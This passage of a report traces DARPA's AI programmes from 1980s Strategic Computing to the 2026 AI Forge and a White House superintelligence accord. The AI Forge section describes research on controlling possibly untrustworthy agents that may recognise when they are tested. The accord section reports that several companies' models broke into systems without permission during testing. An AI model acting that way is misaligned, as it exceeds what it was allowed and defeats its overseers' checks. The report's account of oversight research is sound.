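Carnegie Mellon developed a second system for use on board ship. When it went to sea in 1986 it was still too slow to keep up with events, but the Navy found it useful enough to continue with it. Many of the university's researchers could not get security clearances or did not want them, so they had to test their programs on invented data, hand over a new version twice a year and wait to hear how it had worked. A superintelligence programme run in secret would face this problem on a much larger scale.

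The Navy's task was easier because the software did not have to interpret camera images or react within seconds, and because the officers wanted it and were still in charge of every decision.

### Jack Schwartz and the end of the programme

Money became tight in December 1985, when Congress passed a law to reduce the federal deficit. The administration had requested $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986, but only $104 million was available. The parallel-computing projects lost more than a third of their budget, and some of the applications never got the machines they had been promised.

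The AI research suffered more under Jack Schwartz, a New York University mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. According to the encyclopaedia article *AI winter*, he dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding "deeply and brutally". He thought DARPA should back fields where progress was already gathering pace, and he did not think AI was one of them. Strategic Computing had its largest budget, $132 million, in 1988, so the cuts reflected his priorities as well as a shortage of money.

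The work he stopped included contracts with two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to produce a general-purpose expert system that users could fill with rules about any subject, such as flying or fleet planning. The original target was 30,000 rules applied at 12,000 a second. Neither company came close, and both went back to writing separate systems for individual customers. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1993 that the expert systems of the day "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence". Schwartz had reached much the same view six years earlier.

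After 1990 the remains of the programme merged into a federal effort on supercomputers and networks. Machine intelligence was no longer the goal.

### What survived, and the claim about DART

Speech recognition did best. By the end of the programme, researchers had systems that could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker against moderate background noise, as DARPA had planned in 1983. These systems used the probabilistic approach that Carnegie Mellon had tried in the 1970s.

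Strategic Computing also helped to establish parallel computing. Its best-known machine, the Connection Machine, came from a start-up called Thinking Machines. But 90% of the company's computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The company later went bankrupt. Today's AI models also depend on parallel processing, but they mostly run on chips descended from those made for video games.

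The most celebrated result of DARPA's AI work in this period is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, which the US military used to plan transport during the Gulf War of 1991. Planners had to schedule up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, each with a starting point, a destination and a route. When two movements needed the same aircraft, DART helped planners find the conflict and change the plan. It produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks with older methods.

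Admirers of DARPA often say that DART alone repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years. The usual source is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which attributes the claim to DARPA and gives no figure for either the savings or the spending. The claim could be true. Strategic Computing's AI research cost about $20 million a year in the mid-1980s, so 30 years of AI funding may have come to several hundred million dollars, and the United States sent about half a million troops to the Gulf. But DARPA's own assessment can't be checked without knowing how much the deployment would have cost without DART, and whether the agency counted the computers and chips it had bought for AI research.

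### The objections of the 1980s

The best-organised critics were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began in 1981 as an electronic discussion about nuclear war at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre. Its members thought Strategic Computing would produce "killer robots", and that anyone who designed a chip or studied vision for the programme would be helping to build them. They expected the Army's reconnaissance vehicle to turn into a robot tank, and asked who would write its rules of engagement and how it would recognise friendly troops or children in its path.

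They also doubted that the technology would work. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's leaders, said that AI had been "full of false promises and hype". He and the AI researcher Terry Winograd argued that computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons. Their concern seemed urgent in 1983 because President Ronald Reagan had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles, and DARPA had named missile defence as a job for automated systems.

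Cooper did not answer them well in public. At a Senate hearing on missile defence, Joe Biden and Paul Tsongas asked whether a president would have time to decide before an automated system fired. Cooper called the question hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a carnival. Biden replied that he did not want the missile programme "in the hands of a man like you".

DARPA had better replies available. In its 1983 plan, it argued that intelligent weapons would help the United States defend itself against massed forces and so make a major war less likely. The Pentagon also moved missile defence to a separate office, and Cooper privately doubted that the shield would work. But the separation was incomplete, because that office later helped fund DARPA's parallel-computing projects. Its payments reached $209.2 million by 1992.

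The group's two main objections, that the technology wouldn't work and that it would lead to autonomous weapons, are compatible. An unreliable weapon is dangerous if commanders trust it, and DARPA had good reason to make the technology sound trustworthy. The critics were right that DARPA was promising too much. Their fears about autonomous weapons went largely untested, because the vehicle that worried them could barely stay on a road.

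Two members of the Pentagon advisory panel that endorsed the programme in December 1984, a year after Congress began funding it, had similar doubts about the technology. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, and Robert Everett, president of the defence research company Mitre, both thought AI was less ready than DARPA believed. Everett wanted the military to understand its problems better before buying more computing power. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" and recommended small, powerful computers, which the market was already improving.

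### Why did it fall short?

DARPA had promised that Strategic Computing would produce machine intelligence, and it missed that goal by a wide margin. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Alic argues that calling the programme a failure would be misleading, because it had many aims, which changed as the work went on. That is a reasonable judgement of the portfolio as a whole.

The main reason was probably the technical approach. Expert systems contained only the rules someone had thought to write down, and much of what a pilot or driver knows is hard to put into rules. The methods that did well on speech and road-following relied heavily on learning from data, and Strategic Computing had given little weight to neural networks. Rules were good enough for fleet planning, where the task was narrow and the facts were already in a database. But a better method would not have been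 enough by itself, because 1980s computers were far too slow to train anything like a modern AI model.

Poor integration also hurt the programme, especially the land vehicle. Martin Marietta started work in 1984, but some of the researchers meant to supply the vehicle's vision software did not get contracts until August 1985. The researchers used different programming languages and hardware, and Martin's computers could not run the operating system that most universities used. Roland and Shiman counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing. But better management would not have solved the vehicle's vision problems. Carnegie Mellon's team took integration seriously and still found that software from other laboratories worked badly outdoors, so it wrote its own.

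Some insiders blame the budget cuts of 1986. The cuts slowed work on the parallel computers, but funding for the AI research fell much less that year, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. Another $2 million is unlikely to have produced a general-purpose expert system.

DARPA promised so much for political reasons. Cooper needed applications and dates to win over Congress, and Kelly made the vehicle's targets harder than the researchers advised. Targets with deadlines did no obvious harm in speech recognition, where researchers could measure errors and had a method that kept improving. They did most harm to the land vehicle, because nobody knew how to meet the later targets and the engineers had to keep staging demonstrations.

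A programme today would mostly avoid the technical problem. Current AI models learn from data, and a single model can handle the speech, images and text that DARPA divided among dozens of contractors, which also makes integration easier. A new programme could still choose the wrong method, but frontier companies can already show what their methods can do.

A superintelligence programme would face almost the same political problem. Officials would have to ask Congress for a lot of money before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence, and they would be tempted, as Cooper was, to promise a completion date and point to a rival. Legislators would need advice from people with no stake in the decision. In 1983 they relied heavily on Cooper, who wanted the programme, and on Feigenbaum, who had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

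## What came of DARPA's later AI programmes?

After Strategic Computing, DARPA stopped pursuing a single plan for machine intelligence and went back to funding separate programmes. Some led to technology that millions of people now use, mostly through companies rather than the armed forces. But DARPA largely missed the approach that produced today's AI models.

### The driverless vehicle challenges

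In its defence authorisation act for 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Few research groups were working on such vehicles, and their prototypes often moved very slowly. Congress had also given DARPA the power to award cash prizes. In 2003 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, provided it finished in under ten hours.

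DARPA normally pays researchers as they work. When it offers a prize, it sets the test and pays only the winner, and teams raise their own money and choose their own methods. DARPA barred entrants from using federal funds and hoped to attract people who had never worked on a military problem. It received 106 applications.

DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what went wrong in the race on 13 March 2004. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it left the road on a mountain bend and got stuck on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another. One flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and a high school's entry hit a wall in the starting area. DARPA kept the $1 million prize and called the event a success, citing more than 450 television news segments and over 200 emails from people interested in the next race. These figures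 show that the race drew publicity but not that it led to better vehicles, though attracting new people was one of DARPA's aims.

The second race, in October 2005, showed technical progress. DARPA doubled the prize, received 195 applications and chose 23 vehicles after watching videos, visiting teams and holding a week of trials. The course was 132 miles long, and the teams learned the exact route only two hours before they started. Five vehicles finished, four of them within ten hours, according to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006). Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, had to wait in the desert overnight because the crew following it could not work safely in the dark.

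The improvement was mostly in software. Stanford's car, Stanley, was an ordinary Volkswagen fitted with lasers, a camera and radar. Six computers in the boot combined the readings into a map of where it could drive. The lasers could measure only nearby ground, so the software learned from camera images of ground they had found safe, then looked for similar terrain further ahead. This let Stanley drive faster than it could have with lasers alone.

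The 2005 race cost DARPA about $7.8 million plus the $2 million prize, less than it had spent on the first phase of the Autonomous Land Vehicle in the 1980s. But this comparison understates the race's full cost because it leaves out what the teams spent. Stanford had support from Volkswagen and Intel, among others, and many of the 1,000 or more people on the semi-finalists' teams worked in their spare time. The teams could also draw on two decades of research, some of which DARPA had funded.

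In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city on a former air force base in California, and this time it gave 11 teams up to $1 million each for development. The vehicles had to cover 60 miles of roads and car parks while obeying traffic laws and avoiding cars driven by professional stunt drivers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that about 150 DARPA officials judged them with copies of the California driver's handbook. Six of the 11 finalists finished. DARPA records that Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, came first in just over four hours and that Stanford's crossed the line 19 minutes later.

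The races are linked to today's driverless-car industry mainly through people. Google's co-founder Larry Page watched the 2005 race and later persuaded Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, to start the company's self-driving project, now called Waymo. Thrun recalls in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that most of his early staff were veterans of the challenges, including the director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. The races also produced useful hardware. One 2005 entrant built a spinning scanner with 64 lasers, and its company, Velodyne, sold a later version to other teams and then to developers of driverless cars.

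Thrun writes that self-driving cars "would not exist" without DARPA's leadership. This is hard to believe, since researchers in Germany and at Carnegie Mellon had put self-steering cars on motorways by 1995. The challenges probably brought the industry forward by some years, because they gathered its future leaders in one place and showed a rich company that the problem was solvable. Even so, Waymo did not open its fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix until October 2020, 13 years after the last race.

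The armed forces gained much less from it. Oshkosh, the truck maker behind TerraMax, used some of its technology in an unmanned supply vehicle that it demonstrated to the Army in 2006. But the military fell far short of Congress's target for 2015. DARPA had warned Congress after the second race that the problem of driving safely among soldiers and in cities was still unsolved.

Driverless cars suited a prize because anyone could see whether a car had finished the course, and universities could afford to enter. A prize would suit superintelligence less well, because there is no agreed test for whether it has been achieved and most universities could not afford a frontier training run.

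### The Personalized Assistant that Learns, and Siri

In 2003 DARPA began the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), a programme meant to produce software that could do the office work of a human assistant. The software would sort email, arrange meetings and prepare documents, and would learn its user's preferences instead of relying on a fixed program. DARPA first awarded $22 million to SRI and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon. Press accounts usually put the cost of SRI's project, called CALO, at about $150 million over five years.

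More than 400 researchers worked on CALO. It could collect the papers its user needed for a meeting, transcribe the discussion and keep a list of what people had agreed to do. Every year DARPA tested how much a week of learning improved the assistant's performance, and used the result to decide whether to continue. This was a sensible way to measure learning, because SRI could not pass by programming all the answers in beforehand. *DARPA's Impact on AI*, written by former DARPA managers, admits that the tests were often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, but argues that the pressure led to new insights.

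Adam Cheyer, SRI's chief architect, used CALO every day and built lighter tools from it. One of these, Active Ontologies, let developers connect different services and AI components in a single assistant. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI built a new company, Siri, around it. Siri released a free iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in 2011.

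The gain was commercial partly because US law generally lets non-profit contractors such as SRI keep the patents on inventions made with federal money, while the government gets a licence to use them. The iPhone also gave Siri a huge market and a device that already had a microphone, location data and an internet connection. A phone assistant could be useful even if it only booked restaurants and set reminders, whereas a commander's assistant would have had to work on classified networks, where mistakes matter more. DARPA had versions made for military planning systems, including one the Army used for command and control, but none had an effect comparable to Siri's.

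Cheyer believes that today's phone assistants would not exist without DARPA. The agency paid for the team and much of the software behind Siri. But PAL's main goal was an assistant that learned on the job, and early Siri relied heavily on tasks its developers had set up in advance. Siri, DARPA's most famous AI product, therefore owes more to PAL's work on joining components than to its research on learning.

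### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office and hired John Poindexter, formerly President Reagan's national security adviser, to run it. In 1990 a jury had convicted Poindexter of lying to Congress about secret arms sales to Iran, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The office's main programme, Total Information Awareness, began in 2002.

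Poindexter thought terrorists preparing an attack would leave traces in ordinary records. Taking flying lessons, renting a flat or buying a one-way ticket is innocent by itself, but several people who share an address and do all three might deserve attention. The programme was meant to let analysts search for such patterns across many databases, potentially including travel, financial, medical and communications records. Related projects worked on recognising people at a distance and translating foreign speech. DARPA said its experiments used invented data or information that intelligence agencies already held legally. It also funded software to hide people's names until an analyst had authority to see them.

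Civil liberties groups objected that the government would be searching the records of people it had no reason to suspect. There was also a statistical problem. If 1,000 terrorists lived among 300 million people, a system that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 300,000 innocent people, or 300 for every terrorist. Even if a flag was only a reason to look more closely, looking closely at 300,000 people would have been a large intrusion and would have taken more investigators than the government had.

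In November 2002 the columnist William Safire warned in the New York Times that the programme would create a file on every American. Poindexter's past made it harder for DARPA to reassure anyone. In February 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that required a full report and barred the use of the system against Americans without Congress's approval. DARPA delivered the report in May and changed the programme's name to Terrorism Information Awareness.

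Another of the office's projects, a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, set off the controversy that finally ended the programme. Two senators revealed in July that the bets might cover assassinations, and the Pentagon cancelled the market the next day. Poindexter resigned in August. In September Congress ended the programme's funding and closed his office.

Congress exempted from the ban work on tools for analysing foreign intelligence about terrorism, on terms set out in a classified annex to the act. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two important parts of the programme had moved to a research organisation based at the National Security Agency's headquarters. These were the prototype for linking the various tools, renamed "Basketball", and software that helped analysts work together, renamed "Topsail". Harris's documents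 show that contractors continued this research under a new sponsor. They are not evidence that it led to the agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, although people often connect the two.

Congress could act quickly because the programme was public and DARPA described it on its website. A superintelligence programme that was classified from the start might never face similar scrutiny, and closing one office would not necessarily end the work.

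### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to prizes in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with the government's health research agency, ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Anyone may inspect and reuse this software. Hospitals, power companies and banks depend on it, though many of its maintainers have little money or time.

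The organisers took copies of real programs and planted flaws in them, so they knew what there was to find. A system scored up to two points for an input that proved a flaw was real, for example by crashing the program, and up to six for a repair that left the software working. It could also earn points for judging whether a security warning was genuine and linking its findings correctly. Slow answers lost up to half their value, and a system that made many mistakes lost part of its score. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the points were meant to reflect how much work each answer would save a developer, or waste if it was wrong.

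Forty-two teams entered. At the semi-final in August 2024, they found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15, and found one real bug in SQLite3, a widely used database program, according to DARPA (2024). The best seven reached the final a year later. Each received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models, and its system ran unaided for about 143 hours.

Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Team Atlanta, a group from American and South Korean universities and Samsung, won the first prize of $4 million. Each successful task cost about $152 on average. That figure covers the $359,000 spent on computing and language models in the final (DARPA, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*), but not the two years of development or the $29.5 million in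 prizes.

Not all the planted flaws were hard to find. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at universities that competed, found that a standard technique called fuzzing could uncover 34 of the 63 by itself. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. The finalists found another 22 that fuzzing missed, probably mainly because they used language models. The models helped most when a recent code change hinted at where the flaw was, or when only a carefully structured input, such as a particular kind of PDF, would trigger it.

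The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. The second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Team Atlanta's system kept running and scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. All the teams were weak at repairs, and even the more accurate ones got roughly a fifth of theirs wrong, for instance by stopping a crash without fixing its cause. A general coding agent using a model from early 2025 got 38% wrong, although its repairs had passed all the automatic tests.

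The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, but the counts differ. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, with 11 repairs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 repairs, and Woeste reports 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the organisation that arranged for engineers to check the findings and report them to the software's maintainers. The engineers reproduced all 27, but some were not security problems under the affected project's rules, and maintainers had already fixed others. The number of new and serious flaws was therefore lower than any of these totals.

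All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems, and DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for putting the technology to use. The teams had designed their systems for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, which made them harder to adopt. An industry foundation for open-source security now hosts two of the projects. According to Woeste, the team behind one of them, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 programs, and maintainers have fixed 36. These fixes are better evidence of usefulness than the competition score, because the maintainers had no stake in the contest.

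The teams did not have to train a frontier model, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave them access to theirs. About 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. DARPA set a good problem and a strict test, but the companies had already developed the general ability the teams relied on.

### AI Next and the rise of large language models

Five years before the Cyber Challenge, DARPA had tried to set the direction of AI research itself. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. The total included money for existing programmes as well as new ones.

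DARPA described the history of AI as a series of waves. In the first, people wrote rules for machines to follow, as in the expert systems of the 1980s. In the second, machines learned statistical patterns from data. DARPA thought these systems needed too many examples, broke too easily and could not explain themselves. AI Next was supposed to start a third wave of machines that understood context, reasoned about it and adapted to new situations.

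But the second wave soon went much further than DARPA expected. In 2017 researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. OpenAI used it in June 2018 for its first GPT model, which learned by predicting the next word in a large collection of books. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a thousand times larger. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples in a user's request. Scaling up a second-wave system had produced much of the adaptability that DARPA wanted from the third wave.

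DARPA had funded some of the groundwork. From the late 1980s it made speech and language researchers compete on shared data and common tests, which is still how the field measures progress. Around 2009 it started a programme called Deep Learning, which supported neural-network research at New York University, Stanford and elsewhere. Three years later AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, beat its rivals at recognising images so clearly that most of the field changed course. But AlexNet, the transformer and GPT did not come out of DARPA programmes.

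DARPA's way of choosing projects is a likely reason it missed large language models. The agency asks programme managers what new technical insight they have, and "the same model, but a hundred times larger" would have been a weak answer. It also prefers to spread money among several teams, while a large language model needs one team with a lot of computing power. A shortage of money was not the reason. The cloud company Lambda estimated that the computing for one training run of GPT-3 would have cost about $4.6 million at its prices, a tiny fraction of the AI Next budget.

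In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called it a hypothesis that larger models and more data would keep producing more intelligent systems. He also doubted that existing methods guaranteed human-level intelligence. Models have since improved enormously through greater scale and new training methods, so his caution now looks excessive, although he was right that better algorithms would matter. Turek also pointed out that the Pentagon has less useful training data than people assume. It owns vast numbers of satellite images, for example, but companies train their models on almost everything people have put on the internet.

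DARPA was better at foreseeing the problems these systems would cause. In 2016, when much of the concern was still about Photoshop, it began a programme to detect manipulated images and video, and it later handed the algorithms to the Pentagon's AI office. Another programme developed defences against tricks such as a printed sticker that makes image-recognition software mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA also funded research on explaining AI decisions before the subject was popular. Turek conceded that this work was far from finished, and that large language models can give convincing answers without anyone knowing how they reached them.

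## What is the US government running and funding now?

The US government buys, tests and studies advanced AI, but it leaves companies to train frontier models. Its main public effort to build its own models, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, is for scientific research. DARPA missed large language models and is now paying for research to make them dependable enough for military use.

### AI Forge

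DARPA and the NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026 to research ways to understand frontier models, control them and defend them against attack. The idea came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which assigned DARPA to lead such a programme with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's list of research challenges, argues that companies neglect some military problems because solving them brings no quick profit. In *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), his slides for an August conference, programme manager Matthew Marge wrote, "The market will not solve this organically." This is only partly right, since frontier companies already study how to understand and control their models, and banks also want software that follows instructions. DARPA has a better case on problems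 that few commercial customers face, such as preventing an AI agent from mixing up secret and unclassified files.

Eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges at a workshop in January. The 15 challenges are divided equally among three fields. The first is interpretability, or working out why a model behaves as it does. One challenge is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's inner workings. For example, an AI agent managing supplies might misread a stock figure on Monday and send fuel to the wrong base on Friday. Another challenge is to check scientific work by AI systems that know more than the human experts reviewing it.

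The second field, control, is the most relevant to loss of control. DARPA wants researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, because the goals it learned in training may differ from those of its operators. It asks them to develop secure enclosures that limit what an agent can do, ways to correct an agent while it is running, and models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for help. It also wants better tests, because capable agents can learn to recognise when they are being tested. DARPA hopes this work will prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

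The third field is defence against deliberate attack, for instance by an enemy who has tampered with a model's training data.

Universities do the research. Companies contribute computing power and credits for using their models, and in return they get access to the results and possible recruits, as well as help getting security clearance for their facilities. Defence and intelligence agencies supply problems and data, and receive prototypes. DARPA and the NSF provide the basic funding and choose the projects, while a non-profit, Riverside Research, handles the contracts. Each university can propose one project per round, in no more than five pages. The best teams then pitch in person, and the winners have 12 months to produce something they can demonstrate.

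The published budgets are for individual projects, not the whole programme. In DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, the agency expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million, sometimes more. The first round limited each project to $1.5 million, excluding computing, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. Five projects at that limit would cost $7.5 million plus computing, which is very little for an agency with an annual budget of more than $4 billion.

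It is too early to judge the results. The website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. The organisers have already revised the challenges for a second round, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes. There are now nine, including one on controlling AI that carries out research and development by itself. AI that improves AI is one possible route to superintelligence.

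DARPA plans to update the list every six months. That is sensible given its experience with Joshua Elliott's text-reading software, which a language model made unnecessary after four years of work. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, but the agency wants teams to release their results under open-source licences. Rival states could therefore use any improvement in control too, which would make their systems less likely to cause an accident but possibly more useful as weapons.

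### AI Quantified

DARPA's other relevant programme, AI Quantified, studies how to measure what models can do. DARPA (2024) invited proposals for methods that could give mathematical guarantees of an AI system's abilities. DARPA's *AIQ* explains that current tests resemble quizzes for people, and that there is no reason to expect a model to give the same answer when someone rewords the question.

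DARPA wants a theory that predicts when a model will succeed, how often and why. If a model correctly summarises 98 of 100 intelligence reports in a test, a commander still doesn't know how well it will handle the next report, which may cover a different country and be full of unfamiliar abbreviations.

According to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists develop the guarantees, and other teams test them on real models. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract for some of the testing.

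A complete guarantee for a general-purpose model seems unlikely. Statistical predictions depend on future cases resembling the ones researchers tested, and an enemy will try to make sure they don't. But even a partial theory would be useful, because a superintelligence programme would need to know whether its latest model was more capable or just better at tests. DARPA's earlier programmes suffered from targets that a system could meet without being useful to soldiers.

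### What the Pentagon buys

In August 2025 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg put what is now the Super Intelligence Office under the Pentagon's head of research and engineering to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The head of research and engineering is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and oversees DARPA, as the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* shows. Having one person in charge of both the office and DARPA could make it easier to turn research from AI Forge into something the armed forces use. It would also make it easier to set up a larger programme, though the reorganisation does not provide for one.

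Hegseth's instructions to the office were mostly about speed. Air University reports that he gave it 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for its main projects and required reports at least monthly after that. The metrics measure how quickly staff get new tools, so they would be of little use to a superintelligence programme, which would have to measure how capable its models were becoming.

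The Maven Smart System is the office's best-known purchase. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. The office's previous website, under its old initials CDAO, described the system as a way to combine sensor data and detect objects in real time. Palantir's contract for Maven has grown as more commands have adopted the software, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Vincent reports that use and investment surged again in 2026 after the Pentagon's leaders ordered the office to make Maven a programme of record. A programme of record has a regular place in the budget, so it doesn't depend on finding experimental funding each year.

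The Pentagon also has direct agreements with frontier AI companies. In mid-2025 its AI office signed deals worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and it later had a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. OpenAI's task was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for combat and office work. Because $200 million is a small part of what such a company spends on compute in a year, the money is better suited to adapting existing models than to training a new frontier model. Adapting them could include connecting them to military data or building agents for particular jobs.

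The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast the development of AI more advanced than any that exists today, including AGI, and assess what rival states are doing. It must also propose a policy for adopting and overseeing such systems, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

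This committee is the clearest official sign that the US defence establishment takes AGI seriously as a planning problem, but its task is only to study AGI. It could recommend a superintelligence programme, or conclude that the Pentagon should buy whatever companies produce and prepare for rivals to do the same.

### Who tests frontier models?

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a part in judging frontier models. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. The order gave it and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.

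A company can ask whether a model it is developing meets this threshold. If the model does, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as firms that protect power grids or hospitals. Both steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using this system to require licences for new models.

The test covers only cyber ability, so a model that was superhuman at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. Still, the order puts a defence agency in regular contact with companies about their unreleased models. This falls far short of directing the companies' work, but a national project would need much the same technical knowledge and secure access to models.

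Alongside the voluntary arrangement, the government has powers to restrict a finished model at short notice. In the same month, it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It used existing export controls to do this.

CAISI publishes more of its testing. The Wilson Center lists CAISI's published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, done with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how other agencies use these results when deciding what to buy or how to protect important infrastructure.

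In September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. On the same day, he ordered agencies to adopt the new name. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team and an outside auditor should each verify that this monitoring works. Independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

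The accord covers more dangers than the NSA's test, including biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems without permission. Several signatories had recently admitted that their models had done this during testing. But the accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

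The "Super Intelligence Force", led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is supposed to put the accord into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Despite its name, the force therefore has more to do with supervising companies than with building anything. This approach also conflicts with the idea of a national project, because the companies would keep control of the models and most of the checks on them.

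### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the only one of these programmes in which the government aims to build important new AI models. Researchers are to use its shared supercomputers and data to train scientific foundation models, which learn general patterns from large scientific datasets and can then help with many related problems. The models will also be able to direct robotic laboratories, so a robot could, for example, make and test a battery material that a model proposed.

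Trump's order gave the Energy Department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. The priorities in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* include biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum computing and microchips. Several of these have military uses, and the Energy Department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

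In the order, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and supporters have repeated the comparison. It has some basis, because the Energy Department inherited Los Alamos and other laboratories from the wartime project, and the mission again brings government scientists, universities and companies together under federal direction.

In other ways the two are very different. The Manhattan Project was a secret programme under an army general with one product to deliver, whereas the Genesis Mission is mostly public and civilian and has dozens of aims. These aims can be pursued separately, so a fusion researcher and a drug designer could both succeed without working on the same model.

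The funding differs too. In the Manhattan Project, the government paid for almost everything, including whole towns for the workers, at a cost of about $2 billion at the time, so contractors did not need to expect a commercial market for the bomb. In the Genesis Mission, companies contribute in the hope of earning revenue later, as Host (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*. This saves public money but weakens the government's control, since a company that sees no prospect of revenue can move its engineers to other work.

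The Genesis Mission's computers could still matter for a later superintelligence programme. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, at Argonne National Laboratory. That is about as many chips as xAI's Colossus had when it opened in 2024, though frontier companies have since built much larger data centres. The government could in principle use such a machine to train a large general-purpose model, but it would need to take computing time away from scientists and hire people who know how to train such models. The mission's published plans include neither step.

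### What no public programme does

No public US programme trains a frontier model under defence command with superintelligence as the stated goal. The closest candidates are the Genesis Mission and the Pentagon's agreements with frontier companies. The Genesis Mission builds models, but a civilian department runs it for science. The Pentagon's agreements serve military ends and leave the companies to decide what their next models will be.

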